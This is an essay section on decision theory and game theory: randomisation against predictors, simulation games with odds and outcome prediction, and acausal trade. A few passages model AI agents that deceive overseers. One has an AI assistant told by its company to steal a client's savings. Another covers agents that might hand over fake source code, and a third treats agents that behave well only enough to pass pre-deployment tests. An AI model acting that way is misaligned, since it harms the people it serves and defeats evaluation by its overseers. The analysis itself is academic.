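Let x be the probability that Alice gives to Death being in Aleppo. A causal decision theorist holds x fixed when she compares her options, because nothing she does now can move him. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10(1 − x), staying in Damascus is worth 10x, and the coin is worth 5 − Δ. The values of the two cities add to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and she never has reason to pay for the coin. Yet people who buy it survive half the time, while those who don't almost always die. If Death is right 99% of the time, an evidential decision theorist values each city at only 0.1, so she would buy the coin for any fee below 4.9. Ahmed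 concluded that causal decision theory is wrong.

One reply is that Alice doesn't need the merchant. As she begins to favour Damascus, she grows more confident that Death is there, which makes Aleppo look better, and the reverse happens if she begins to favour Aleppo. Her deliberation settles only when she is evenly divided between the cities. Something other than her reasons then has to break the tie. If Death can't foresee how it breaks, she already has the equivalent of a coin toss without paying for one.

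Wolfgang Schwarz made this reply in *Dicing with death*, a blog post, and worked out how each theory's followers would do on average under different assumptions about Death's abilities:

| What Death can predict | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

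Ahmed's argument depends on Death predicting the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz questions whether causal decision theory really scores 0 in this case, because he doesn't think the theory recommends that Alice stay undecided. While she is undecided, she can be certain of meeting Death, so each of her options looks better than staying undecided. But if she becomes certain that she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves the fee. So she can't settle on any option, and the theory doesn't recommend one.

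Schwarz, who describes himself as a friend of causal decision theory, finds this a little awkward but also sees some appeal in it. Suppose Alice must give up her arms to use the coin. If she is fairly sure she will do so, then Death's location is random, and she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her arms. He grants that deciding to toss the coin is the best of the unstable states she could be in.

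Lu doubts that Death could predict the tie-break at all. Alice's past behaviour is a poor guide, because she has never been in this situation. Death could simulate her reasoning, but Lu argues that the simulation would also become evenly divided and get no further, since the last step seems random even to her. But Death may be able to predict a step that seems random to Alice. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that an agent could use a predictable tie-break, such as alphabetical order. As evidence that people are not good at being random either, they mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If Alice is ordinary software, Ahmed's assumption is quite natural, because a simulator can copy everything in her program, including the way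 she breaks ties, but not the output of a separate random device.

Lu also compares Death to a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar on her hand. She should use it against a goalkeeper who watches her movements and reacts. Lu then imagines a goalkeeper who chooses a side as she walks onto the pitch and closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her score against him. Death, who has already made his appointment, is supposed to be like this second goalkeeper. But if the second goalkeeper really does save 99% of penalties, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time and the others about 1% of the time. The comparison will probably persuade only people who already accept causal decision theory. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists fare badly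 if Death has this power and they can't randomise for free, but blames their situation.

The disagreement is about whether to pay for the coin. If the coin is free and Alice thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, all three options are worth 5 under causal decision theory, which therefore allows her to toss the coin.

### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a trap for causal decision theorists that they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and Alice may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted Alice wouldn't buy. The prediction is right 75% of the time, so whichever box Alice buys has a 25% chance of containing $3. Buying a box therefore loses her 25 cents on average, so she should buy neither.

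A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway. The seller has put money in at least one of them, so Alice must think one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That makes it worth at least $1.50, and it only costs $1. If Alice learns about the offer a day early, when the seller has already made her prediction, Alice will even pay 20 cents to cancel it, because she expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents. Even if the seller were right only 51% of the time, she could put in $2.02 instead of $3 and still make about 1 cent per sale.

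If Alice lets a fair coin choose the box and the seller can't predict how it will land, she has at least a 50% chance of getting the $3. On average, she gains at least 50 cents and the seller now loses money.

This depends on the seller not having the same random bits. In a variant by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, a predictor simulates Alice and puts $3 in the box that the simulated copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither box, the predictor puts the money in one at random. Alice and her copy follow the same policy, which is to toss a fair coin and buy the box it selects. If their coins are independent, they choose different boxes half the time, and Alice's expected gain is

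1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

If the copy runs on Alice's own seed, it always chooses the same box as she does, so her box is always empty and she loses $1. If the copy has her random bits with probability c, her expected gain is $0.50 − $1.50c, so she should refuse to play if c is more than 1/3.

Alice can still expect to profit if she and her copy flip somewhat biased coins, as long as the flips are independent. If each buys box 1 with probability t and box 2 otherwise, they choose different boxes with probability 2t(1 − t), and Alice's expected gain is 6t(1 − t) − 1 dollars, which is positive for t between about 0.21 and 0.79. For a single sale, a secret key works as well as a coin if the predictor has to invent the copy's key.

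Cooper and colleagues ask whether Alice, a causal decision theorist who suspects that she is the predictor's simulation, would follow the policy she would have committed to in advance. She does if she and the simulation can toss independent coins. Tossing a fair coin is then both the best policy and the only one that is rational under her theory. If the simulation can't randomise independently of her, the best policy is to buy nothing, but no reasonable beliefs about being simulated will make her stick to it. If she expects to buy nothing, she infers that the predictor has put $3 in a random box. A box then seems worth buying for $1 if she is real, and she has nothing to lose by taking one if she is simulated. She therefore buys a box and loses her dollar. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their approach has to assume independent randomisation.

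### Is it unfair to punish randomisers?

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that Alice will randomise. The decision to use a coin should be as predictable as any other, so if Alice uses one, she pays $1 for an empty box. The rule resembles Nozick's, and one could object that it rigs the test. One can invent a predictor to punish any trait, including the use of a particular decision theory, and Alice's poor results against it wouldn't show that she had chosen badly.

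Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no decision theory can do best in every problem, since there could always be a problem that rewards people for using a different one. They object to causal decision theory because its followers voluntarily lose money when they could decline and lose nothing. Alice can also decline, by keeping her dollar, when the seller punishes anyone who tosses a coin.

The complaint is stronger if the predictor punishes Alice for how she reached her decision. Suppose Alice and another buyer each choose box 1 half the time, Alice by tossing a coin and the other buyer on a whim that nobody can predict. A seller who empties the boxes only for Alice is objecting to the coin itself, while a seller who empties them for both buyers is responding to their odds. When Alice can randomise, she chooses her odds just as she would otherwise choose a box.

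A predictor can punish randomisers even if it looks only at actions. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that runs four simulations with independent random bits and leaves both boxes empty unless all four copies do the same thing. If Alice tosses a fair coin, all four copies buy the same box 1 time in 8, and she buys the other one in half of those cases. Her expected result is 3/16 − 1 dollars, a loss of about 81 cents. With n simulations it is 3/2ⁿ − 1 dollars, so adding a second simulation turns her expected gain of 50 cents into an expected loss of 25 cents. It is hard to call this unfair, because anyone whose copies behaved as Alice's did would get the same result, however they decided.

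Alice can still make a small profit against four simulations by randomising less. Her best policy is to refuse about 95.4% of the time and buy a box otherwise. All four simulations then refuse about 83% of the time, and when they do, the predictor puts $3 in a random box. She makes about 1 cent per offer on average.

A predictor who can read Alice's policy directly could be much stricter. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice has a bottle of wine, which the predictor poisoned the day before if it foresaw any chance that she would drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. Her best policy is never to drink. But if she is a causal decision theorist and is certain she won't drink, she concludes that the wine is safe and wants to drink it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem remains under any reasonable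 theory of whether she is simulated.

Here the charge of unfairness is stronger. A physical agent can't reduce its chance of drinking to exactly zero, because its hardware may fail. Simulation couldn't enforce the rule, because more than a third of the time even a million runs would miss a one-in-a-million chance of drinking. Commenters on *Cheating Omega* ran into the same problem with a predictor that fills the box only for people who are certain to take one box. Nobody would qualify, because anyone might die before choosing. One commenter suggested lowering the requirement to a probability above 99.95%. Alice could meet that, and randomising would then gain her at most 50 cents.

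Punishing randomisers can also be bad for the predictor. If Alice expects the seller to leave both boxes empty, she won't buy one even if she is a causal decision theorist, and the seller makes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who keeps Alice buying by removing the money only if she sees Alice toss a coin. Alice then has a causal reason not to randomise, so she picks a box outright and falls into the original trap. Bob can't do this from a distance, because he would have to see the coin and respond before Alice opened the box.

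In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that punishes randomisers damages its own record. If Alice has a 75% chance of taking one box and the predictor treats her as a two-boxer, it will be wrong three times in four, and later choosers who hear about this will have less reason to trust its forecasts. Bob doesn't have this problem, because the agents he deals with never find out whether his predictions were right.

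## What changes if the partner learns your odds but not your action?

Private randomness hides how Alice's coin lands, but her odds are part of her policy, and Bob may be able to work them out from her program or from statistics about similar agents. Hiding the outcome was enough to give her an even chance of escaping Death, but a trading partner who wants her favours can accept some risk of not getting one.

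### A threshold for trade

The following calculation is original, and it needs only the favours from the first section. Suppose Bob loses c by doing Alice a favour and gains b if she does one for him. Let p be the probability that she does her favour if he is going to do his, and p₀ the probability that she does it if he isn't. She can't see what he does, so she is responding to her own forecast of him. Bob expects pb − c if he deals with her and p₀b if he doesn't, so he deals when

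(p − p₀)b > c

If Alice never does favours for people she expects to refuse her, p₀ is 0 and the condition becomes p > c/b. For a favour that takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver, Bob deals with her as long as p is above 1/3.

Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin before each favour. Bob knows the odds, so he expects 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 from dealing with her and does his favour every time. He doesn't need to forecast her action. The coin seemed like a way to end the trade in the first section because it would make his forecasts right only half the time.

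| Alice's chance of reciprocating | Bob's expected gain if he deals | Does he deal? | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 0.34 | 0.02 | Yes | 2.66 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | No | 0 |

The trade still happens, but the coin gives Alice better terms. She does best with odds just above 1/3, where she keeps nearly all the benefit.

To stop the trade, Alice has to make p and p₀ nearly equal. If she tosses the same coin whether or not Bob deals with her, he expects 1.5 from her for nothing and does her no favour in return. She then loses 0.5 on average. Refusing every time also makes p and p₀ equal, but she loses nothing, and a simple program with no secrets can do it. Randomness adds only the responses in between, such as a 50% chance of a favour if Bob deals and 20% if he doesn't. The difference of 0.3 is too small to persuade him to deal, but Alice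 still gives away a favour one time in five.

### How many runs does Bob need?

If Alice's choices depend on a secret key, Bob can estimate p by running her decision many times, inventing a new key for each run, and counting how often she does the favour. With n runs, the standard error of his estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is never more than 1/(2√n). With 10,000 runs it is at most 0.005, so about 95% of the time his estimate will be within one percentage point of the truth. The length of the key makes no difference, just as a pollster needs about the same sample in a large country as in a small one.

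Bob often needs far fewer runs. If Alice's odds are even and his threshold is 1/3, a sample of 100 runs will put her on the wrong side of the threshold less than 1 time in 2,000.

Sampling errors matter more when Alice sets her odds close to the threshold. At 0.34, an estimate from 10,000 runs will fall below 1/3 about 8% of the time, and Bob will refuse to deal. At 0.35 this happens about once in 4,000 times, so she should probably give up the extra percentage point. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) models a similar problem. One player commits to odds but can reveal them only through N independent plays, and the other estimates the odds from those plays and responds as if the estimate were exact. One question in the paper is how far the first player should depart from the odds that would be best against a fully informed opponent.

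Bob could also judge his runs more strictly. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a simulator may test an agent up to n times and deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. An agent that misbehaves with probability ε passes n tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is under 1% for ε = 0.01 and n = 500. The tests screen out bad agents and give an agent that would like to misbehave a reason to behave well most of the time.

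If Bob deals with Alice only when she does the favour in all of 20 runs, an Alice with odds of 0.9 passes just 12% of the time, and her best policy is to always do the favour. But the rule makes Bob turn away agents he would profit from, since he could expect 1.7 from dealing with that Alice. The rule benefits him only if Alice foresees it and changes her odds.

### Two kinds of simulation

So far Bob has learned Alice's odds at no cost. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Lewis Hammond and Vincent Conitzer study games where Bob can pay a fixed cost to simulate Alice before choosing his action. He then picks whatever is best for him given what he has learned. (In the paper, Alice simulates Bob.) They look for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only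 their own.

They distinguish two things Bob might learn. In outcome prediction, which they call pure-strategy simulation, he learns the action Alice will take, including how her coin lands. In odds prediction, or mixed-strategy simulation, he learns only the probabilities of her actions. Alice may be the same agent in both cases.

Suppose Alice sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Bob. One robot always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, while a fourth picks one of the three at random when the game starts. Bob beats all four if he can predict outcomes, but only the first three if he can predict just the odds. Rolling a die to choose among those three doesn't help Alice, because Bob's simulation shows him which one she sent. Against the fourth robot he learns only that each move has a 1/3 chance, which is no use to him. *On Stackelberg Mixed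 Strategies* (2017) likewise distinguishes committing to a mixture of actions from choosing at random which single action to commit to.

A secret key makes Alice equivalent to the fourth robot, as long as Bob can't read it. If the key were in her source code, she would be one of many deterministic robots, and Bob's simulation would show him which one.

### How shading destroys trust

The paper's simplest example is a trust game in which Bob decides whether to trust Alice or walk out, and Alice decides whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Bob's payoff first.

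| | Alice cooperates | Alice defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bob trusts her | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Bob walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without any prediction, Alice would defect if Bob trusted her, so he walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose Bob can predict Alice's action, but doing so reduces his payoff by 1. There is now an equilibrium in which Alice defects only 1% of the time. Bob predicts her action 80% of the time and trusts her only if she will cooperate. The other 20% of the time, he trusts her without predicting. Defecting gets Alice 100 only when Bob doesn't predict, so it is worth 20 on average, the same as cooperating. Predicting saves Bob a loss of 100 in 1% of cases, so its average benefit equals the 1 he gives up. On average, Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 18.8.

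Suppose instead that Bob can learn only her odds. If she cooperates with probability p, trusting her is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) to him. That is at least 0 when p is at least 100/120, or about 83.3%. As long as he trusts her, Alice can expect

20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p

She gets 20 if she always cooperates and about 33.3 if she lowers p, her probability of cooperating, to the threshold of 83.3%, so she lowers it. Bob then gains 0 from trusting her, and running the simulation reduces his payoff, so he would do better to walk out without simulating.

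Making the simulation cheaper doesn't help. Bob has to pay for it before he learns Alice's odds, and he can't get the money back. Once he has paid, he will trust her if her odds give him any expected gain, so she has no reason to give him enough to cover what he spent. If he trusts her without simulating, she always defects. He therefore walks out in every equilibrium.

The same thing can happen in the exchange of favours. Alice's best odds there were just above 1/3, which left Bob with almost nothing, so if learning those odds takes him even a little effort, he loses by dealing with her. A private coin can therefore end a trade if prediction takes Bob effort and Alice can't resist shading her odds. This is a poor defence if Alice wanted to trade. In the trust game, she loses the 20 she could have had if Bob had been able to see her action.

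The result also depends on Bob always doing what is best for him once he knows her odds. If he could commit to trusting her only when those odds were at least 95%, and she knew it, she would meet his demand and expect 24, while he would get 14 minus the cost of simulating. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) make the same assumption in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, which rules out threats the simulator would not want to carry out, and they say that dropping it would be worthwhile future work. The assumption may be a bad fit for acausal trade. Functional decision theorists are supposed to choose policies by asking how others will respond to them, and if Bob reasons that way, he might well hold out for better odds.

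### What outcome prediction could do

That 2023 paper covers only outcome prediction, and its results are more encouraging. In its main example, someone is considering hiring a company's AI assistant to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If she trusts it but the company has told it to steal everything, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she doesn't hire the assistant.

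The company then shares some of the source code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to find out what the assistant will do. In equilibrium, the company instructs the assistant to steal 7% of the time, and she simulates it five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If she could learn only the odds, the company would lower its rate of cooperation to 80%, her expected gain would be zero before she paid the programmer, and both would lose all the gains that simulation had made possible.

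Kovařík and colleagues prove that the benefit extends to any game in which distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, apart from some special cases with ties. If the cost of simulation is low enough, some equilibrium leaves both players better off than any equilibrium without simulation. The simulator doesn't simulate more often as the cost falls. The saver still has to simulate five times in six to deter the company from stealing, and a lower cost only makes the company steal less often.

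Outcome prediction can hurt either player in other games. If Bob wins 1 by naming the same number as Alice and loses 1 otherwise, predicting her number helps him at her expense. In all zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, outcome prediction can only help the simulator. As in Damascus, a private coin helps Alice in such games because Bob can learn that she picks each number equally often and still not know which one to name.

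Bob can also suffer from his own ability to predict. The next table again gives his payoff first.

| | Alice picks left | Alice picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bob picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, left is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so she picks it, and he picks down and gets 2. If she knows he always predicts her action, she can pick right. His best response is then up, which gives him 1 and her 2. If he always predicts her odds but can't see the outcome, she does better still. Here too, the coin lets her offer him just enough to choose up, because up and down are equally good for him if she picks left a third of the time. If he breaks the tie in her favour by choosing up, he gets about 0.67 and she gets about 2.33.

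### Partial trust

Odds prediction becomes useful again if Bob can trust Alice a little. In a second example, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues add a middle option to the trust game. Bob's choices are now in the columns, and his payoff still comes first:

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Alice defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

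If Bob knows that Alice cooperates with probability p, he prefers full trust to partial trust when

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2%. Between 71.4% and 88.2% he prefers partial trust, and below that he walks out.

Alice gets about 29.4 if she cooperates 88.2% of the time and Bob trusts her fully. If she cooperated 71.4% of the time, he would trust her only partially and she would get about 14.3, so she chooses 88.2%. Bob then expects about 5.9 from full trust, because she has to offer him at least as much as he could get from partial trust. Partial trust is a better alternative for him than walking out, so simulation can now be worthwhile.

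But Alice simply using these odds can't be an equilibrium. If Bob were sure of them, he would choose partial trust, which is worth the same 5.9 without the cost of simulating. Alice would then defect every time, since that gets her 25 instead of 10. Bob will only simulate if he is unsure which policy he will find.

Both players therefore have to vary what they do. If simulating Alice reduces Bob's payoff by 1, Alice uses the 88.2% policy 96% of the time and a policy of certain defection the other 4%. Bob simulates her about 31% of the time, trusting her fully if he finds the first policy and walking out if he finds the second. The rest of the time, he trusts her partially. Bob gets about 4.6 on average and Alice about 17.2. Without simulation, both would get nothing. The equilibrium holds as long as simulating reduces Bob's payoff by less than about 4.8.

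Alice randomises twice here. She first chooses randomly between policies, and Bob can learn the result by simulating her, which gives him a reason to pay. The result of the coin she tosses within the 88.2% policy stays private.

The paper proves that this works more generally if some intermediate level of trust has a higher ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does, and if Alice values full trust highly enough compared with the lesser kinds. In the example, Bob risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, a ratio of 0.4, and risks 100 to gain 20 with full trust, a ratio of 0.2. An option that only halved the stakes of full trust, risking 50 to gain 10, would achieve nothing, because Bob could already get the same result by tossing his own coin between full trust and walking out.

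### What if Alice knows Bob's move?

Partial trust stops helping Bob if Alice can see how much he trusts her before she decides. She can then defect whenever he trusts her partially and cooperate five times in six when he trusts her fully. Bob gains nothing either way, so he again has no reason to simulate her.

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing her own, odds prediction never creates an equilibrium in which both players do better than before. The proof assumes that she never picks a response when another would be better for one player and no worse for the other. She can respond as harshly as possible to every action except the one she wants Bob to take. If he takes that action, she can leave him only what he could have guaranteed himself anyway, so he has no surplus to offset the resources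 a simulation uses.

This may matter for acausal trade, where the partners are supposed to predict each other. If Alice can foresee Bob's exact action, she knows as much as if she had watched him. But if she can foresee only the odds that he trusts her fully, trusts her partially or walks out, the equilibrium with partial trust is still available. So Bob may need private randomness to profit from predicting her.

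### Choosing a venture together

Odds prediction can also help when players must both coordinate and trust each other. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob must choose the same one of two ventures without talking. If they choose different ones, both get nothing. Either player can also opt out and receive 1. Once in a venture together, they play a trust game. If Bob trusts Alice and she cooperates, each gets 20. If he trusts her and she defects, she gets 40 and he loses 99. If he walks out instead, she loses 99, and he gets 9 in the first venture or 10 in the second.

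Without prediction, Alice expects Bob to leave either venture, so she opts out, and so does he. If Bob can predict her odds, she has to cooperate about 90.8% of the time in the first venture or 91.6% in the second before he will trust her. She slightly prefers the first venture and he prefers the second. In the new equilibrium, she usually picks the second but occasionally picks the first, which gives Bob a reason to simulate her. If a simulation reduces his payoff by 0.9, she picks the first 10% of the time and he simulates her about 99% of the time. On average, he gets 9 and she gets about 21.7.

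This also works in similar games if the players have different favourite ventures and Alice would suffer badly enough if Bob opted out. But the equilibrium is fragile. If Alice strayed too often, Bob would start simulating her every time. She would respond by always choosing her own favourite, which would give him no reason to simulate her, and both would soon go back to opting out.

Deciding whether odds prediction creates an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, so no known method can do this for every large game in a reasonable time. The general problem is also hard for outcome prediction, but Kovařík and colleagues found that it becomes easy for games with randomly chosen payoffs if simulation takes few resources.

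### A password that makes cooperation possible

In some games, Alice and Bob can cooperate only because she has a secret. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob invites Alice to join him in a startup that would earn each of them 100. Alice would then put her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If Bob guesses the password, he gets 200 and she gets −10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to prison and gets −999.

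There are 456,976 possible passwords, so if Bob couldn't simulate Alice, he wouldn't try to guess hers and they would go into business together. If he can easily predict her password, he will steal her money. She expects this and turns him down, so both of them lose 100 because he can predict her.

Odds prediction doesn't cause this problem. Bob can learn that Alice picks each password with equal probability, but he could have assumed that anyway. Guessing is worthwhile for him only if he has a better than 91.7% chance of being right, so in this example Alice would be safe even if she tossed a coin to choose between just two passwords.

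Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues combine a similar puzzle with the partial-trust game. If Alice makes a profit, she has to lock it behind one of three passwords, and a wrong guess loses Bob twice as much as a right one gains him. If Bob can predict only Alice's odds, both players can do better than in any equilibrium without simulation. If he can predict her actual choice, Alice almost always opts out, because Bob would steal any profit she made. Hiding the outcome therefore prevents cooperation in the simple trust game but makes it possible here, so neither kind of prediction is better for the players in every game.

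Alice needs the password to stop Bob from taking her money. A partner with no causal contact with her couldn't take it even if he knew the password, so this argument for privacy applies mainly to agents who can causally affect each other.

### How much of this applies to a distant partner?

These models assume that only one player can simulate the other. Acausal trade needs prediction in both directions, since Alice must also be confident about what Bob will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when each player is a program that can run the other, some cooperative equilibria require random bits that both can read. Partners who have never been in contact may have no such bits.

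In these games, both players also know what a simulation costs, and the results depend on it. Alice's 4% chance of certain defection in the partial-trust game was right only for a cost of 1. At a cost of 2, it would have to be 8%. But Alice has no way to find out what an acausal partner like Bob pays for computing power, or whether he has already simulated agents like her for some other reason and can reuse the results for free.

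Even if Alice knew the cost, she would have to guess which equilibrium Bob had in mind. Every equilibrium of the original game, including the one where Bob walks out, is still an equilibrium when Bob can predict Alice's odds. If Alice always uses one fixed policy and Bob expects it, simulating her tells him nothing new. Neighbours might settle on a better equilibrium by talking or by trial and error, but distant partners have to reach it by reasoning alone.

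The simulator in these papers also meets the agent it has simulated. Kovařík and colleagues warn that simulation can fail even then, because an agent might hand over fake source code or change its code afterwards. The simulated agent also has to be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Bob never meets Alice, and if Armstrong is right, he doesn't know that she in particular exists, so he can't trust her, test her or refuse to deal with her as an individual.

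He may also know her policy only roughly, and that might be enough. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games in which one player commits to a policy and the other can tell only some of the first player's actions apart. In randomly generated games, a little of this information gave most of the benefit of full observation. However, the players in those games know whose policy they are observing, and he may not.

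The c/b threshold depends on much less than the equilibria do. It doesn't matter to Bob whether p describes one agent's coin or a whole population. Suppose he knows that 60% of agents like Alice return a favour, and that none would if he did no favours himself. Every agent might toss a coin weighted at 60%, or 60% of them might always reciprocate and the rest never do. Bob expects 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 in either case, so he deals with them all. A partner who works from statistics has already allowed for what he doesn't know about Alice, including the result of her private coin toss.

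## Do private coins break the link between agents who reason alike?

A partner whose choices are logically correlated with Alice's doesn't need to simulate her or estimate her odds. But if their shared reasoning leads Alice to toss a coin, it leads her partner to toss one too.

### Why similar reasoners agree

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) compares rational players to a girl and a boy in different parts of America who each divide 507 by 13. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39, the boy's answer doesn't change, but she now has a better idea of what it is. In the same way, a player who works out that cooperating is rational can expect equally rational players to have worked it out too. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, expect the same of each other, and take this into account when they choose.

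He tried the idea on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. One of the six had tossed a coin to decide. If all twenty had done that, each could have expected $42.75.

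Another friend noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. His guess was close to the actual result. A distant partner who resembled Alice could estimate her odds the same way, from its own inclinations. The experiment is weak evidence about ideal reasoners, since Hofstadter's letter never told the players that they were all supposed to be perfectly rational, and some of them cooperated for reasons such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector.

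### Twins with separate coins

Suppose Alice and an exact copy of her play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without private coins, they always make the same choice, so they get either 2 each or 1 each.

Now let each twin cooperate with probability p, using a private coin. Both cooperate with probability p², both defect with probability (1 − p)², and Alice is the lone defector with probability p(1 − p). She expects

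2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p

Fair coins give each twin 1.5, but the best value of p is 1, which means not randomising. The same is true with Hofstadter's payoffs, where each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which rises until p reaches 1.

Alice would do better if she alone tossed a coin. A fair coin would get her 2.5 against a twin who always cooperated. But her twin reasons as she does, so if she decides to toss a coin, her twin does too. Given p, the two coins are independent, so she can't infer her twin's result from her own. Their choices of p are still correlated, as are their decisions to use a coin at all.

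If Alice cooperates with probability p and her twin with probability q, her expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p. A causal decision theorist holds q fixed and sets p to 0. Someone who thinks the twin's probability will equal her own replaces q with p, gets 1 + p, and sets p to 1. Decision theorists therefore have the same disagreement whether or not the twins have coins.

The twins don't have to be perfect copies either. A copying error or hats of different colours might stop them from writing the same words on a whiteboard, but probably won't affect whether they cooperate. If Alice gives probability s to her twin's odds matching hers, and otherwise treats q as fixed, raising p by one percentage point changes her expected payoff by (2s − 1)/100, so she should cooperate if s is above 1/2. The threshold would be the same if neither twin had a coin.

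A designer who builds both twins can ignore the dispute about acausal reasoning. Her choice of p causes both twins to use it, so even a causal decision theorist in her position would set p to 1. *Anthropic decision theory* makes a similar point about imaginary brands that force their bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist has no reason to put one on, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want them all to wear one.

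### Is the choice the action or the odds?

Suppose the twins reach the same verdict by shared reasoning, to cooperate or to defect, and each twin's private key reverses it with probability ε. Before Alice finishes thinking, she considers both verdicts equally likely. Her action is then still evidence about the verdict, and therefore about her twin's action. The twins act alike with probability (1 − ε)² + ε².

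| Chance that a key reverses the verdict | Chance that the twin cooperates if Alice does | Chance that the twin cooperates if Alice defects | Each twin's expected payoff if the verdict is to cooperate | Gain compared with a verdict to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |

As ε rises, the correlation between the actions, (1 − 2ε)², falls faster than the gain from a cooperative verdict, 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.25, the correlation has fallen by three-quarters and the gain by half.

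This matters if Alice treats her final action as her choice. She would then cooperate only if the twins act alike more than 75% of the time, which requires ε below about 0.146. If she instead treats the verdict as her choice and lets the key determine her action from it, a verdict to cooperate is better at every ε below 1/2.

The second description fits an agent who actually follows her key. If Alice could overrule the result after seeing it, she would be making a further choice, and her twin would make it too. At ε = 0.5 the verdict no longer affects what either of them does, but they have still chosen alike, since both decided to let a coin determine their actions.

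### When the players must not match

Private coins can also help agents who reason alike. In another of Hofstadter's games, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who don't know each other's identities. Anyone may ask for the money by telegram, but the trillionaire pays only if exactly one person asks. If the players reason identically and don't randomise, either all twenty ask or none do, so nobody gets the money.

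Each player can instead roll a private twenty-sided die and ask only if a particular number comes up. The chance that exactly one player asks is

20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ = 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.377

No other odds do better if all the players use the same ones. Each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning, worth almost $19 million on average. With a very large number N of players, each asking with probability 1/N, the chance that somebody wins is still about 37%.

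A player whose die comes up wrong may be tempted to send a telegram anyway, since otherwise she is certain to get nothing. If the other nineteen obeyed their dice, sending one would give her a 37.7% chance of winning. But they face the same temptation, and if everyone gives in, twenty telegrams arrive. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores the die when it goes against her never decided to obey it. He imagines a button that rolls the die and sends the telegram only if the roll comes up right, with no chance for her to intervene.

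A shared die was better than separate dice in the earlier guessing game, where Ada's team had to match, but it would be useless here because all the players would read the same number and act alike. Twenty copies of Alice with the same secret key would fail for the same reason, while with separate keys they could win 37.7% of the time. Numbered players wouldn't need keys or dice, because they could all see that player 1 should ask, but strangers have no agreed numbering.

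Coins can even raise the twins' expected payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma if a lone defector gains enough. If that payoff is 6 instead of 3 and each twin cooperates with probability p, each expects 1 + 4p − 3p². This peaks at about 2.33 when p = 2/3, compared with 2 if both always cooperate. Coins help because the twins receive 6 in total when they choose differently and only 4 when both cooperate.

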